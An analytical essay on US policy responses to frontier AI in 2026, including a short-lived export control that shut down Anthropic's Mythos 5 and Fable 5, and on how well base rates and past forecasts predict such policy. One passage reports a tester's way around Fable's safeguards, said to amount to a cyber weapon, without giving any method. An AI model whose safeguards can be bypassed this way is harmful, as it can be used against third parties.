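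Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials had 60 days to set up this framework. On 3 August they said they had met the deadline, but they did not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Fortune, 2026). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Anyone scoring the order from public documents would have to mark this item "not verifiable", like a third of the items in the AI Action Plan.

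The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, replaced Biden's equivalent. It gives the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others 11 tasks with deadlines of 90 or 120 days, including an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and a classified annex. It applies to companies only as suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no supplier should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agency heads can waive this requirement for up to a year. A second memorandum, NSPM-12, dealt with cloud security for national security systems, according to the Wilson Center.

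### Eighteen days of export control

The letter of 12 June was different because it bound a developer. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including foreign staff at its own offices, could use Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

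*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes conflicting accounts from Sacks and Anthropic. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow flaw, which exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

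The law was uncertain too. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also concluded that using software remotely was not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

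On 26 June the department exempted a group of trusted partners from the export control on Mythos, and OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen users of its own new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the control entirely four days later. In return, AEI reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. A senior Commerce official later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the control beforehand and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

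### Whether any review had asked for this

None of the American reviews compared here appears to have recommended a licence for foreign users of a commercial AI model. One of the 2025 plan's main aims was instead to get American AI into as many countries as possible, and the Commerce Department was running an export programme for that purpose when it cut off every foreign user of two leading models. Whitford and Dress (2026) write in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, a trade report for MLex, that the plan's emphasis on security looks prescient, but that the White House's response to security problems has "veered" from it.

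Other parts of the response did have roots in earlier advice, most clearly the May testing agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024, under Biden, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation said it had renegotiated them to reflect the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The security memorandum orders a reserve of outside AI experts who could help the government when needed, similar to the reserve of digital specialists that the National Security Commission on AI had proposed. No public evidence connects the two, and a reserve is an obvious idea for a government short of technical staff.

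The export control rests on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the same must-pass defence act that created the commission. Officials turned to the export law in an emergency, but the commissioners had nothing to do with it.

### Do shocks make past rates useless?

June 2026 may show that base rates from ordinary years are a poor guide to a crisis. On 11 June a forecaster could have cited the president's nine-day-old order disclaiming mandatory licensing, and would have put the chance of a compulsory licence within a month at almost zero. The disclaimer covered only its own section of the order, so Lutnick did not formally contradict it, but few readers would have paid attention to that limit. The commentator Collin Hogue-Spears, quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, called voluntary review "the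 legal ceiling" on what the executive could do without Congress. That was a careful reading of the statutes, but the department still found one that let it stop a model, though not one that let it demand a copy.

Lawfare, a legal affairs site, argues that the next shock could be harder to handle because nobody can recall an open model after its release or a chip after its export, and officials who feel caught unprepared may adopt very restrictive rules. If so, governments could act faster and make worse policy than the past record suggests.

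The opposite view is that a crisis changes the timing of government action more than its content, because officials under pressure use what already exists. The June control fits this view. The reported problem was a way round a model's safeguards, which an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one, so a rule based on nationality was poorly matched to the problem. Lutnick used export law because it was available and could take effect the same day, and his department had already used the same kind of letter to block sales of advanced chips to China. The Hart-Rudman report on homeland security is the standard example of old advice being taken up again after a shock.

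Jordan Tama's adoption rates for US national security commissions, about 50% after a crisis and 31% otherwise, allow a rough test. A forecaster can combine the two:

P(effect) = P(shock) × P(effect, given shock) + P(no shock) × P(effect, given no shock)

With an even chance of a shock, the expected rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 31%, or about 40%. A crisis raises the rate substantially, but the earlier rate still matters. Tama's data cover security commissions before 2007, and an AI shock could have larger effects.

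This calculation applies only to measures that somebody has recommended. The export control skipped the usual steps of a review's recommendation and an official response accepting it. One department wrote and sent it. The record is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a given proposal will take effect, but a poor one for predicting drastic government action that nobody proposed.

Drastic measures may also be short-lived. By autumn the US was back to voluntary commitments, a response the earlier record would have predicted. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The same day he announced an accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The vice president praised working with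 companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026), and the Speaker of the House promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

The old rates assume that companies will resist duties on themselves, as they mostly did in the cases so far. That assumption now looks weaker. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and checks before release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory third-party testing two days before the export control arrived.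 A forecaster should raise the odds of a US law, though not by much until the companies support a particular bill, because they can easily favour regulation in general and still oppose every clause.

### How earlier forecasts of AI policy did

Forecasts of AI capability have a much better-documented record than forecasts of AI policy, and the two are easy to confuse. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, skilled generalist forecasters put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 2%, and specialists put it at about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is good evidence that both groups underestimated the technology, but it doesn't show whether they can predict what a parliament will do.

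There is much less evidence on forecasts of policy itself. Platforms such as Metaculus have asked users about individual AI bills and orders, but no published scorecard seems to score those questions separately. Expert panels have mostly covered benchmarks, jobs and risks.

Even a good score on policy questions would need careful interpretation, because most proposed measures fail. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where 0 is perfect. Suppose one of 20 proposed laws passes. A forecaster who gives each law a 5% chance scores 0.0475. One who gives each law no chance scores 0.05, which is almost as good, despite being certain that the law that passed would fail. One who gives each law a 20% chance scores 0.07, the worst of the three. Forecasters can therefore get good average scores by expecting nothing to happen, but a forecast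 of government responses to advanced AI is mostly useful for identifying the measures that will pass.

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released in April 2025, gives the most detailed published picture of government responses. In the scenario, officials care most about the leading model's hacking abilities. In February 2027 China steals the leading company's model, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. In October 2027, after a leak about a misaligned system, the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company.

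The scenario correctly predicted that AI's cyber abilities would prompt the White House to act, but the first forceful intervention came in June 2026, eight months earlier than in the story. So far, it has also been wrong about the government's relationship with AI companies. The fictional government draws closer to one favoured company, while the real one shut down a leading company's models and then signed the same accord with six firms. The scenario can't be given a Brier score for its political events because it described a single path and gave no probabilities for them. It may still prove more accurate about 2027.

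Forecasts based on how a particular policy route works have held up better. In 2025 the Computing Research Association judged that the CREATE AI Act could not pass on its own, and that judgement still held in the summer of 2026. It was based on knowledge of Congress and did not require predicting how fast AI would improve.

### Questions that will soon have answers

Several events in the next few months would let forecasters start a proper record, provided they write their numbers down first.

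The accord's 31 December deadline for companies to hire external safety auditors comes first. The administration's AI task force chairs and company leaders agreed on it on 3 December, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which calls the accord "nonbinding". The six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). One checkable question is whether all six will have publicly named an outside auditor by the end of December. Hiring an auditor is an output and costs these companies little, so the chance that most of them do it is high. A better question is whether the auditors can publish their findings, which the deadline does not settle.

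Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" in early October 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). It began work in the middle of that month with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. If the 120 days began when the work did, they end around the middle of February 2027. Reviewers have mostly met their deadlines, so the task force will probably report close to that date. Judging by the same record, ministers or Congress are much less likely to act on the report soon afterwards.

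In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills in Congress that would create a regulator for frontier AI inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which they describe as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and is the only one with sponsors from both parties. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. None would override stronger state laws.

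Whether one of these bills becomes law by the end of 2028 is a separate question from whether its main duties apply by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment, so if it were signed in the second half of 2027, most of its duties would not apply to developers until 2029, the year a new president takes office.
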